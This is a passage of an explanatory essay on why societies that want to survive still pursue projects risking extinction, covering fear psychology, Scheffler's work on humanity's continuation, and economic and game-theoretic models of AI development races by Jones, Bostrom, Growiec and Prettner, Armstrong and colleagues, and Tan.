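# Why societies that want to survive still take risks of extinction

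## The puzzle and the explanations on offer

Human extinction is the permanent end of the human species, and an extinction risk is the probability that some event or project causes it. Religious traditions have long described the end of the world, but the secular idea that humanity might cease to exist goes back only to the Enlightenment, according to Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Many of the dangers that now worry researchers come from human activity. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, list advanced artificial intelligence, climate change and war between nuclear states, along with pandemics and natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Societies could choose not to create some of these dangers, yet they have pursued projects that some of their own members thought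 could kill everyone.

### The argument

Some people find this conduct so odd that they doubt whether anyone really believed in the danger. Their reasoning runs as follows.

1. People strongly want to survive.
2. A society believes that a certain project could kill everyone.
3. People who want to survive do not pursue what they believe could kill them.
4. So the society will stop the project, and if it does not stop, it never really believed in the danger.

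The conclusion assumes that conduct reveals belief, so anyone who keeps working on the project or paying for it must not have been convinced by the warnings. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) starts from a similar thought, that few people would prefer to destroy the world, since even the greedy and the reckless need a world in which to pursue their aims. But he infers that if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake, which allows for people who want to live but misjudge the odds.

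Each premise can be false. Most people want to survive, but that phrase covers several separate wishes, and not everyone holds all of them. In one of Coleman and colleagues' US surveys, 66 percent of participants said that extinction within a hundred years would be bad, 27 percent said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7 percent said it would be good.

The premise about belief is vague about who holds the belief and how likely they think the danger is. A society has no single mind, so "the country believed it was dangerous" may be true of a few physicists, of most voters, or of the minister who signs the order. The word "could" fits a chance of one in a million as well as one in three.

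The claim that people avoid whatever could kill them is false, since they drive cars and consent to operations. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a society does what its members want.

### Three meanings of "survival instinct"

EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Self-preservation (survival instinct)* defines the instinct as the tendency of living organisms to act in ways that improve their chances of survival. The definition concerns one organism and its own life, but in discussions of extinction the same phrase has to cover fear of immediate danger, the considered wish to go on living, and the wish that humanity continue. In *The instinct (or lack of) to save the planet*, a short popular article about climate change, Toal (2021) says that humans have an evolved instinct to survive but lack one for saving the planet.

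**Fear of immediate danger.** Animals defend themselves differently as a threat comes closer. *The ecology of human fear* (Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues, 2015) describes a sequence worked out largely on rodents. An animal that leaves its nest to feed, with no predator in view, becomes more vigilant. It typically freezes when it detects a predator, and flees or fights when the predator attacks. Some theorists reserve "fear" for the response to imminent or tangible threats and use "anxiety" for the response to abstract or remote ones. *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (LeDoux, 2022) argues that humans inherited a circuit that detects threats and starts defensive behaviour, but not fear itself, which is a conscious experience produced by the cognitive circuits of the cortex. On either account, the inherited response depends on detecting a threat, and a small chance of a laboratory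 accident in twenty years' time involves no smell, movement or pursuer to detect.

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reviewed experiments in which volunteers waited for an electric shock. Their bodies reacted more strongly to the prospect of a bigger shock, but the probability of receiving it made no difference unless it was zero. In another study, people would pay about $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, a less frightening outcome, they would pay $1 and $18. A low probability therefore does not by itself explain why people stay calm about a risk, because a small chance of something vivid can frighten them nearly as much as a large one.

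Delay matters more. When an experimenter told volunteers that a shock would come in three, six or twelve minutes, the twelve-minute group had a lower heart rate than the others. Imagery matters too. People offered more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than against death from all causes, although all causes include terrorism. Both effects make extinction less frightening, because it usually lies years off and nobody remembers one. Yudkowsky draws a parallel with research on flood plains, where residents treat the worst flood in recent memory as the worst that can happen.

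This kind of fear concerns the animal's own body and does not grow with the number of others at risk. Sharing a danger can even remove a cue for fear. Loewenstein and colleagues describe panics that spread as people watch others hyperventilate or collapse, but people in a crowd that looks calm see no such signs. People who are not alarmed by a hazard do not take precautions against it, a result that Weber (2006) found across several domains and applied to global warming in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*. Extending findings about shocks due in twelve minutes to catastrophes due in fifty years is a large extrapolation, and no experiment covers it.

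People can have a **considered wish to go on living** without feeling afraid. It leads them to wear seat belts and get medical check-ups, and they can take account of a small and distant risk if someone calculates its probability. But this wish gives them no special reason to avoid extinction. Growiec and Prettner point out that a purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish a risk of dying alone from an equal risk of dying with everyone else, because both shorten that person's life by the same amount. People who care about their descendants do have a reason, because extinction would also prevent their children from living on after them.

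**The wish that humanity continue.** The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives the fullest account of people's wish that humanity continue. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks the audience to imagine living a normal life span while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. In a variant taken from P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, nobody dies early but no more children are born. Scheffler conjectures that most people would react with profound dismay, and that many activities, such as cancer research, would come to seem pointless. Yet world leaders do not treat the fact that everyone now alive will die as a crisis. Scheffler concludes that in one respect humanity's survival matters more to people than their own survival.

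The comparison supports less than that. Everyone now alive will die in the infertile world too, and the only difference is that nobody will follow them. The comparison can therefore show that future generations matter without showing that they matter more than the living. Scheffler also offers a more direct choice, between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the only human left, and would choose the earlier death without hesitation. But some people might make the same choice for selfish reasons, because they would not want to live in total solitude.

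Scheffler's other distinction, between depending on humanity's survival and being motivated to secure it, bears more closely on the puzzle. People's projects may lose their point if humanity has no future, yet people may still feel little drive to protect that future. In his lectures, Scheffler argues mainly for dependence. He also explains that people rarely notice it because they take humanity's future for granted and almost never have reason to feel what losing it would mean. People can therefore care deeply about humanity's survival without acting on that concern. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that laypeople in Britain and the United States want extinction prevented but do not regard it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves enough survivors to recover.

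### Preferring survival and putting it first

People who prefer survival to extinction would choose it if other things were equal, but they might still accept some added risk of death in return for something else they want. If they gave survival absolute priority, they would refuse any added risk, however small, whatever they stood to gain. Philosophers call such a ranking lexical, because a dictionary also sorts words by the first letter before considering the second. The argument works only if people give survival absolute priority, but its opening premise is only that they prefer it, even if strongly.

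People who want to live still accept some risk of death. A woman who drives across town to see a friend accepts a small chance of dying in a crash, and nobody concludes that she wants to die or doesn't know that driving is dangerous. A patient with a worn-out knee accepts the risk of an operation in order to walk without pain. A patient with a failing heart may accept a much larger risk, because refusing the operation is also dangerous. Defenders of a risky project can reason like the heart patient if they think that stopping is dangerous too.

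Economists measure such trade-offs with the value of a statistical life, which is the amount of money people give up for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction. If 10,000 people each pay $500 to lower their risk by one in 10,000, they together pay $5 million to prevent one death on average. Any finite value indicates that people trade safety against other things.

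Driving shows that people can want very much to live and still take a known risk of death, but the comparison with extinction is imperfect. A driver risks mainly her own life and the lives of people near her, whereas a project that could end the species endangers people who never agreed to it, including everyone who might have been born later. Driving may also be weak evidence that people deliberately weigh the risk, since Loewenstein and colleagues note that many people feel little fear of car accidents.

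Opinions about extinction show the same pattern. In a survey by Coleman and colleagues, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But another American sample, asked to rank it among eight issues, placed it sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

### What everyone wants and what the society chooses

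Saying that everyone in a society wants X is different from saying that the society chooses X. A society's choice may be the outcome of a vote, a cabinet meeting or a general's order, or just the combined result of what many people do separately. The phrase "collective preference" blurs this difference because it can mean either what most members want or what the procedure selects.

A lower extinction risk is a public good because everyone benefits from it, whether or not they helped reduce the risk. This can create a collective action problem, in which the best choice for each party leaves everyone worse off if all make it. Every member of a society may want the risk reduced but leave the work to others. *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks*, Quist's summary of the journalist Bryan Walsh's book *End Times*, repeats Walsh's comparison of climate change to a workplace dispute in which nobody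 takes responsibility because everyone is implicated.

The choice can also lie with very few people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that a handful of political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably decide whether to deploy AI able to transform the economy. If they are unusually tolerant of the risk, or feel that rivals leave them no option, humanity "as a whole" may act more boldly than the average human would. The paper infers the leaders' boldness from their public appearances and careers, which are suggestive evidence at best, but the logical point holds without it. Ordinary people seem to recognize that they have less influence. Participants in the study by Coleman and colleagues rated the ability to reduce extinction risk on a seven-point scale, giving governments 5.8 and a typical citizen 3.0.

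### Seven explanations

If the argument fails, we need another explanation for why societies risk extinction, and at least seven are available. The one that comes from the argument itself is disbelief in the risk, which can be sincere. Growiec and Prettner observe that researchers and policymakers easily dismiss a risk as speculative if it has never materialised, however large it is.

Denial, by contrast, means refusing to accept a threatening fact, its implications, or one's own part in it. It often works through motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to reach the conclusion they want while feeling impartial. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, quotes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* on having been slow to take the danger seriously: "I didn't want to think too much about it". Fear can also make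 people avoid thinking about a danger. Loewenstein and colleagues cite an old experiment in which a frightening message about dental hygiene led people to avoid the subject afterwards.

Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less obliged to act as more people share the situation. A person who feels just as responsible may still be numb to the scale of the loss. Quist reports that the psychologist Paul Slovic found sympathy can begin to fade as soon as two people are in need instead of one.

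| Explanation | What happens | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | People honestly think the danger is negligible | Asked in private, with nothing to gain from either answer, those who press on give a probability near zero |
| Accepted gamble | People believe in the danger and judge the benefit worth it | A sole decision-maker with no rivals also goes ahead, and stops if the benefit shrinks |
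| Competition | Each party fears that others will go ahead without it | A party stops once it is sure that its rivals have stopped |
| Group procedures and lone actors | The rule for deciding, or one person able to act alone, overrides what most members want | A change in who decides alters the outcome although nobody's wishes have changed |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Each person leaves it to the others to object | The same person objects less often as the number of others who could object rises |
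| Denial and motivated reasoning | People push the danger away because accepting it would hurt | Those with most invested in the project give lower estimates than outsiders with the same information |
| Weak feeling for large numbers | Billions of deaths move people little more than thousands do | Concern barely rises as the stated death toll grows, even when people accept the figures |

One case can fit several rows. For example, a company in a race has a motive to play down the danger, and its staff may come to believe what they say. The predictions are therefore most useful where a researcher can change one condition and hold the others constant.

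### What the evidence can show

No one can watch human extinction happen and then study the decision that led to it, so researchers rely on formal models, experiments, surveys and historical cases. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, summarises the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's argument that societies can learn from experience to manage ordinary shared resources but get no such lessons from rare global catastrophes. A formal model can refute the claim that people who want to live would never risk extinction, by proving that certain assumptions are enough to make them do so, but it cannot prove that real people satisfy those assumptions. Experiments can isolate a cause by changing a group's size or decision rule, though the stakes are only small sums of money or brief discomfort, and participants know that they will go home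 afterwards. Surveys record what people say they value and expect, but the answers change with the wording, as they did for the question about the highest priority. Scheffler concedes that conjectures about how people would react to doomsday are impossible to verify. Historical cases involve real stakes and real institutions, but they are few, each has several causes, and the participants often had reason to justify themselves in their accounts. Humanity also survived every case on record, so a good outcome cannot show that the risk was small.

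## Models in which people who want to live accept the risk

Economists can model a decision-maker who values life, knows the odds, has no rivals and makes no mistakes, and work out whether that person would ever choose a project that might kill everyone. This tests the assumption that people who want to survive do not pursue what they believe could kill them, which underlies the suspicion that societies never really believed in a danger. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper published in an economics journal the following year, does this for advanced AI. Its decision-maker often goes ahead, though a small change in the assumptions can reverse the choice.

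### Growth against a yearly risk of extinction

In Jones's simplest model, using the AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g and exposes humanity to a probability δ of extinction for each year of use. Society decides only how many years, T, to use it. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones treats all the growth and danger as happening in a single moment, so T measures how intensively society uses the AI, in years' worth of use. Survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever.

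One more year of use raises everyone's consumption by g, but it also carries a probability δ of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones needs to know what a year of life is worth, and takes the answer from the value of a statistical life. A typical American figure is $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it. Jones writes this ratio as v(c), because it changes with consumption c. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

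δ × v(c) ≤ g,

which means that use continues until v(c) has risen to g/δ.

Jones supposes that AI would raise growth to 10 percent a year, against about 2 percent in the United States over the past 150 years. People at first value a year of life at six years' consumption. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent, the expected loss from the first year of using AI is 6 percent of a year's consumption and the gain is 10 percent, so they begin. As they grow richer, they value each year of life more, and they stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the expected loss in the first year is 12 percent, which exceeds the gain, so they never begin. The loss equals the gain at a yearly risk of about 1.7 percent (10 percent divided by six).

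### Why the shape of utility matters so much

How long people continue below that break-even point depends on how much they enjoy extra wealth. Economists describe this with utility, a number for how good a situation is for a person. Utility rises with consumption but flattens out. For example, a second car adds less to a person's life than the first. Risk aversion measures how sharply utility flattens.

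In Jones's model, with today's consumption set to 1, a person with a risk aversion of 1 has logarithmic utility, 6 + ln c, where c is consumption. Every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7, so utility grows without limit. A person with a risk aversion of 2 has a utility of 7 − 1/c. Today's life is worth 6 to both people, but for the second person the first doubling adds only 0.5 and the next 0.25, and utility stays below 7 however much consumption grows.

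When the yearly risk is 1 percent, the person with logarithmic utility keeps going until consumption has risen 55-fold. This takes 40 years of growth at 10 percent a year, over which humanity faces a 33 percent chance of extinction. The person with a risk aversion of 2 stops after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. A person with a risk aversion of 3 stops after 2.4 years, at an accumulated risk of 2 percent. When the yearly risk is 2 percent, all three refuse from the start.

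Jones calls the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up", but the choice depends heavily on which is used. Someone with logarithmic utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the yearly risk were 1 percent, but none if it were 2 percent. Two societies with identical wishes could therefore choose differently, one using the technology for decades and the other banning it at once, only because they disagree about an estimate that nobody can check.

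The model's decision-maker wants to live and believes in the danger but still goes ahead, so wanting to survive and recognizing the risk are not always enough to make a society stop. But the model is weak evidence that real ministers or engineers have reasoned this way, because an economist who can choose the risk and the degree of risk aversion can make it fit a society that stops as easily as one that goes ahead. It also leaves out competition between developers, since a single planner chooses for everyone.

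Even in a society without rivals, people could disagree about how much risk to accept. Jones points out that a year of life is worth fewer years of consumption to a poor person than to a rich one, so poor people should be more willing to accept the risk for a chance at much higher living standards.

### Longer life as the prize

In a second version of the model, society faces the risk of extinction only once, when it adopts the technology. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10 percent a year instead of 2. Jones also considers an AI that makes consumption unlimited immediately, and one that cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest risk of extinction at which adopting the technology is still the better choice.

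| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For a person with a risk aversion of 2, unlimited wealth barely raises the acceptable risk, but a longer life raises it about sixfold. If a year of life today is worth 6, the whole future without AI is worth 325 in Jones's formula. Faster growth raises this to 342, and faster growth with a halved death rate raises it to 458. Developing AI is the better choice as long as the chance of survival times the value of the future with AI exceeds 325. The acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/342, or about 5 percent, with faster growth alone, and 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent, with the halved death rate as well. The gap is large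 because extra money can't raise the value of a year above 7, while each extra year of life adds almost 7. Jones writes that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", since someone who might die of cancer or of AI cares about the total risk of dying.

Lowering the discount rate, the rate at which a benefit loses value the further in the future it lies, favours caution if AI only makes people richer. But if AI also halves the death rate, a lower discount rate pushes the acceptable risk above 90 percent. This is partly because the model holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster. Jones still finds a large effect with a fixed number of births each year. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the number of people alive, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility without discounting will accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

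Other assumptions lead to far more caution. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner consider growth of 30 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 percent and a risk aversion of 1.5. Their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of only 0.28 percent, though with logarithmic utility the figure is 45 percent. Most of the gap with Jones comes from how far they place present consumption above the level at which life has no value. Their results imply that it is about 47,000 times that level. With a risk aversion of 1.5, utility is then so close to its upper limit that growth can add almost nothing, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. In Jones's model it is worth six, a figure based on the trade-offs that people and governments actually make.

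The same cautious planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over the main decisions. At a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after that date counts for about 0.3 percent of the total.

### Bostrom's surgery argument

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), also centres on longer life. It compares developing superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die if nothing changes.

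The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

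(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 percent.

The arithmetic is correct, but the threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would fall to 33 percent. Bostrom also considers people who care less about years further in the future. At a 3 percent discount rate, which he treats as medium, the threshold for the choice between now and never is about 44 percent. Risk aversion over years of life has a smaller effect. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, but the degree of aversion that he takes from health economics lowers the threshold only from 97 percent to about 93 percent.

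The comparison also assumes that waiting is impossible. When Bostrom allows a delay during which researchers make the technology safer, the launcher no longer accepts a risk near 97 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's formula without discounting recommends waiting about nine years, until the risk is about 19 percent. Another year of work would then cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5 percent of people would die during that year. In his more detailed models, the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers can learn most from studying the finished system.

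All these calculations count only people who already exist, so the loss from extinction is the years those people would have lived. Including future generations could change the answer completely. If the world's population stayed at its present size, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived would be the same. The launch would then put the whole future at risk without adding any years to it, although it might still make those years better or protect humanity from other dangers. Bostrom leaves this wider calculation for later work, but mentions his earlier argument that, if future generations count, very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

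Critics object that the calculation also misrepresents the people it does count, who want more than additional years for themselves. Many want their children to have good lives and do not want the world to end, which is the attachment that Scheffler describes. Bostrom suggests that old people's care for their grandchildren, which favours waiting, may roughly cancel young people's care for their grandparents, which favours speed. This accounts for concern for particular living people but not for the wish that humanity continue after they have all died.

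The comparison with surgery has the same weakness as the comparison with driving, since a launch would endanger people who never agreed to it, including healthy young people who have time to wait. Bostrom accepts that old, sick or poor people would gain most from an early launch. Adding up life expectancies does not settle who may decide for the others. It also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent subjugation, and other routes to a longer life. Bostrom grants that effective treatments for ageing would justify a much longer wait.

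In the text, Bostrom presents 97 percent as a threshold for life expectancy and states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Read that way, the figure is a break-even point rather than advice to accept such a risk. But he heads his table of thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk", and in his abstract he describes even high probabilities of catastrophe as often worth accepting, so readers who took the figure as a recommendation had some reason to.

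### The paradox of doom

Jones and Bostrom ask how much danger people would accept. Growiec and Prettner study how learning about a danger affects people's patience, and conclude that this effect can weaken the case for prevention.

One reason for people to discount future benefits is that they may not live to enjoy them, although their children may. Growiec and Prettner show that individual deaths do not affect the discount rate in a family line of constant size whose members value their descendants' lives as much as their own. The discount rate then equals M, the yearly probability of extinction. If M is 0.1 percent, there is a 90 percent chance that someone will be alive to enjoy a benefit due in a hundred years. If M is 1 percent, the chance is 37 percent, and if M is 10 percent, it is about one in 38,000.

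People who raise their estimate of M should therefore care less about distant benefits. Preventing extinction brings mostly distant benefits, so Growiec and Prettner expect people to invest less in it as the danger grows. They make an exception for measures that people believe will lower M. But lowering M is the purpose of prevention, so the exception could cover nearly all preventive measures.

A simple case shows how much of the paradox remains. Suppose humanity gets the same utility u every year until it becomes extinct. Adding up the years, each weighted by the chance of reaching it, gives a future worth u/M. That is 1,000u when M is 0.1 percent and 10u when M is 10 percent. Now suppose a measure permanently cuts M by 0.01 percentage points. This raises the value of the future by about 111u in the safer world, but by only about 0.01u in the more dangerous one. The same cut is worth about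 11,000 times less in the more dangerous world because the remaining danger will probably end humanity soon anyway.

This difference arises partly because 0.01 percentage points is a tenth of the smaller risk but only a thousandth of the larger one. But even if the measure removed a tenth of the risk in both worlds, it would gain 111u in the safer world and only 1.1u in the riskier one. The paradox is real for a danger that returns every year and that people can reduce only slightly.

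For a danger that strikes only once, the opposite is true, and the case for prevention grows with the risk. If the probability of extinction is p and survivors can expect a future worth V, removing the danger gains p × V. Removing a 1 percent risk gains 0.01V, and removing a 10 percent risk gains 0.1V. Other, permanent risks would make V smaller, but the gain would still be proportional to p. If the main danger from AI lies in a single transition, as in Jones's second model, a higher estimate of the risk is a stronger reason to act.

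The paradox is also a doubtful explanation of what societies do now. Growiec and Prettner observe that political decisions are made as if M were close to zero, and people who ignore a danger cannot have become impatient because of it. The theory is about what might happen if people took the danger seriously, and the paper gives no evidence that doing so makes them less patient.

### What selfish people would pay for safety

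People who accept a gamble may still want better odds. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that society will develop AI and asks how much it should pay to make AI safer. Jones again starts from the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's national income (GDP) per head in the United States. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

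How much to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. Jones's main case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, of which spending could eliminate at most half. Spending equal to a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk, lowering it to 0.75 percent. On these assumptions, people who care nothing for future generations should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. If they also valued one future generation as large as the present one, they should spend 29.5 percent.

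Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The best amount for selfish people to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs, but zero in a third of them, where the risk was very low or money could do little to reduce it. Someone may therefore want to live, believe the danger is real and still see no point in paying to reduce it.

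The method is less reliable for large risks, because economists derive the value of a statistical life from small risks to individuals, such as dangerous jobs. Paying $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk is already hard, and by the same multiplication, avoiding a 50 percent risk would cost $5 million, which few people have. Even so, actual spending is so low that it would be too little even if the method's estimates were far too high. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has surely risen since, but 1 percent of American GDP alone is roughly $300 billion. Jones concludes that society is very likely spending too little, even from a selfish point of view.

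Given this finding, accepting the gamble may explain why a society goes ahead with a dangerous project, but it does not explain why the society fails to buy cheap protection, unless people think the protection would not work. Jones's model also has one representative person who pays for everyone and receives the whole benefit, so nobody in it can leave the cost to others.

### Shared and individual risk

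Jones's models treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's own risk is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and that their view could lower the acceptable risk.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner cite the economist Arthur Robson, who argued that natural selection favours a preference for risks that individuals run separately over identical risks that they all run together. Imagine two family lines in which every member has a 10 percent chance of dying before having children. In the first, the deaths are independent, so about a tenth of each generation dies and the survivors can have enough children to replace them. In the second, all the members of a generation survive or die together. After 50 generations, there is only a 0.5 percent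 chance that anyone in the second line is left, even though each member faced the same risk as in the first. Growiec and Prettner infer that people may be more willing to risk their own deaths than humanity is to risk extinction.

The argument concerns the preferences that selection would favor, and people may not have them. The shared dangers of the past were mostly droughts or epidemics that destroyed one group and spared others, whose descendants could inherit greater caution, but the extinction of the whole species leaves no survivors to inherit it. Laypeople surveyed by Schubert, Caviola and Faber did not see extinction as uniquely bad, so they showed little sign of a special aversion to it. If people do have one, Jones's estimates of acceptable risk are too high, and fewer of the projects that endangered everyone can have been risks their societies willingly took.

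## Models in which competition defeats a shared wish to survive

Jones's models leave out rivals and people who let others pay for safety. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has models that include both. In some of these models, all the parties want to survive and understand the risk, yet end up in more danger than any of them would have chosen.

### Who pays for safety

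Suppose that a $10 billion measure would cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. If people value a statistical life at $10 million, the cut is worth $100 to each of them. In a country of 300 million people, the total benefit is $30 billion, three times the cost. Yet nobody has a selfish reason to pay. A billionaire who bought the whole measure would spend $10 billion for a personal benefit of $100. Someone who gave $33, an equal share of the cost, would fund one 300-millionth of the measure, for a personal benefit worth far less than a cent. Each person does best if the others pay, so if everyone acts selfishly, nobody buys the measure.

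A government can solve this problem by taxing everyone $33, which leaves each person $67 better off. But no authority can tax every country, and a government that counts only its own citizens' lives ignores most of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge it would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They put the benefit at $646 billion, counting only American lives, valuing each at $7 million and discounting heavily. If the same cut in risk cost $1 trillion, the United States would lose by paying for it alone, but a coalition of countries could gain by splitting the cost.

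Leaving the cost to other countries could therefore explain why no country pays for the trillion-dollar package, but not why the United States spends less than the benefits to its own citizens alone would justify, as Shulman and Thornley argue it does. Officials may doubt the estimates, and the 0.1-point figure is a judgment that the chapter defends only briefly.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

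A country that fails to pay for safety leaves an existing danger in place, but competitors in a technology race create the danger themselves, and precautions slow them down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, set at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, every team suffers a disaster.

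A team's enmity, e, measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum skill of 1, and neither knows its own skill or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time. A team that then lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point, but adds a point of disaster risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway. It gains a full point and loses half a point, so it makes the cut, and its rival does the same. Both keep cutting until safety falls to 50 percent. A win is then worth only half as much, so a further cut brings no net gain. Each team still wins half the time, because both have cut equally, but half of all races now end in disaster.

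For n teams that know nobody's skill, the safety level at which cutting stops is

μ / (e × n),

or complete safety if that number is above 1. Five teams in the same situation reduce safety to 20 percent. If the two teams had an enmity of 0.5 instead of 1, they would keep complete safety.

Knowledge can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum skill of 2, the formula gives complete safety when nobody knows anyone's skill. If each team knows its own skill, weak teams take risks to make up for their weakness, and the chance of disaster is 33 percent. If both teams know both skills, the leader cuts its precautions whenever the other team is close behind, and the chance rises to 42 percent. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge where enmity is low and skill counts for little. Extra teams can also lower the risk if skill counts for a lot and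 each team knows only its own skill, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks.

The model shows that careful teams can drive each other into a disaster that none of them wants. But the 50 percent figure holds only if the teams hate losing as much as they hate disaster. If disaster means extinction, few people hate a rival's success that much. In the example above, two teams with an enmity of 0.1 would not cut their precautions at all. The model also assumes that somebody will build the AI, so no team can prevent the danger by staying out.

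Some laboratory behaviour resembles behaviour in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also took account of their opponent's last move.

### A shared catastrophe that cancels out

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a worse disaster makes the teams more careful, because losing to a rival looks mild by comparison. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the disaster makes no difference in a race to deploy first.

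Two countries can deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work that humans do. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and it is then worth V to the country that deployed it. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each country D. In the simplest case the winner takes the whole prize, and the payoffs are

- for the country that deploys first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
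- for the other country: −(1 − π)D.

The second country suffers the catastrophe too, although it did nothing. So the term (1 − π)D appears in both lines and cancels when a country compares going first with going second, leaving πV − I. The country prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

A country without a rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, which has a payoff of zero, so it would wait until πV was greater than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the values of V between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where a country with a rival deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If π is 0.9, I is 1 and D is 1,000, a country with a rival deploys once V passes 1.1, but a country without one would wait until V passed 112. If D is 10,000, the first threshold stays at 1.1 and the second rises to 1,112. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide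 region without deterring a country that has a rival. Tan infers that a "warning shot", a serious accident that falls short of extinction, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

A country that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI is one percentage point more likely to be safe, going first reduces its expected loss by 10 when D, the loss from a catastrophe, is 1,000, and by 100 when D is 10,000. This incentive grows with D, so the people most afraid of catastrophe may race hardest.

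Tan proposes two remedies, which work on different parts of the sum.

**Liability.** The cancellation ends if whoever deploys an unsafe AGI must pay a penalty that its rival does not. A penalty of D would close the suicide region, but Tan recommends 2D so that the developer also accounts for the rival's loss. Nobody could collect a fine after extinction, so developers would have to deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan accepts that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller deposits would still delay deployment and that they suit disasters people would survive.

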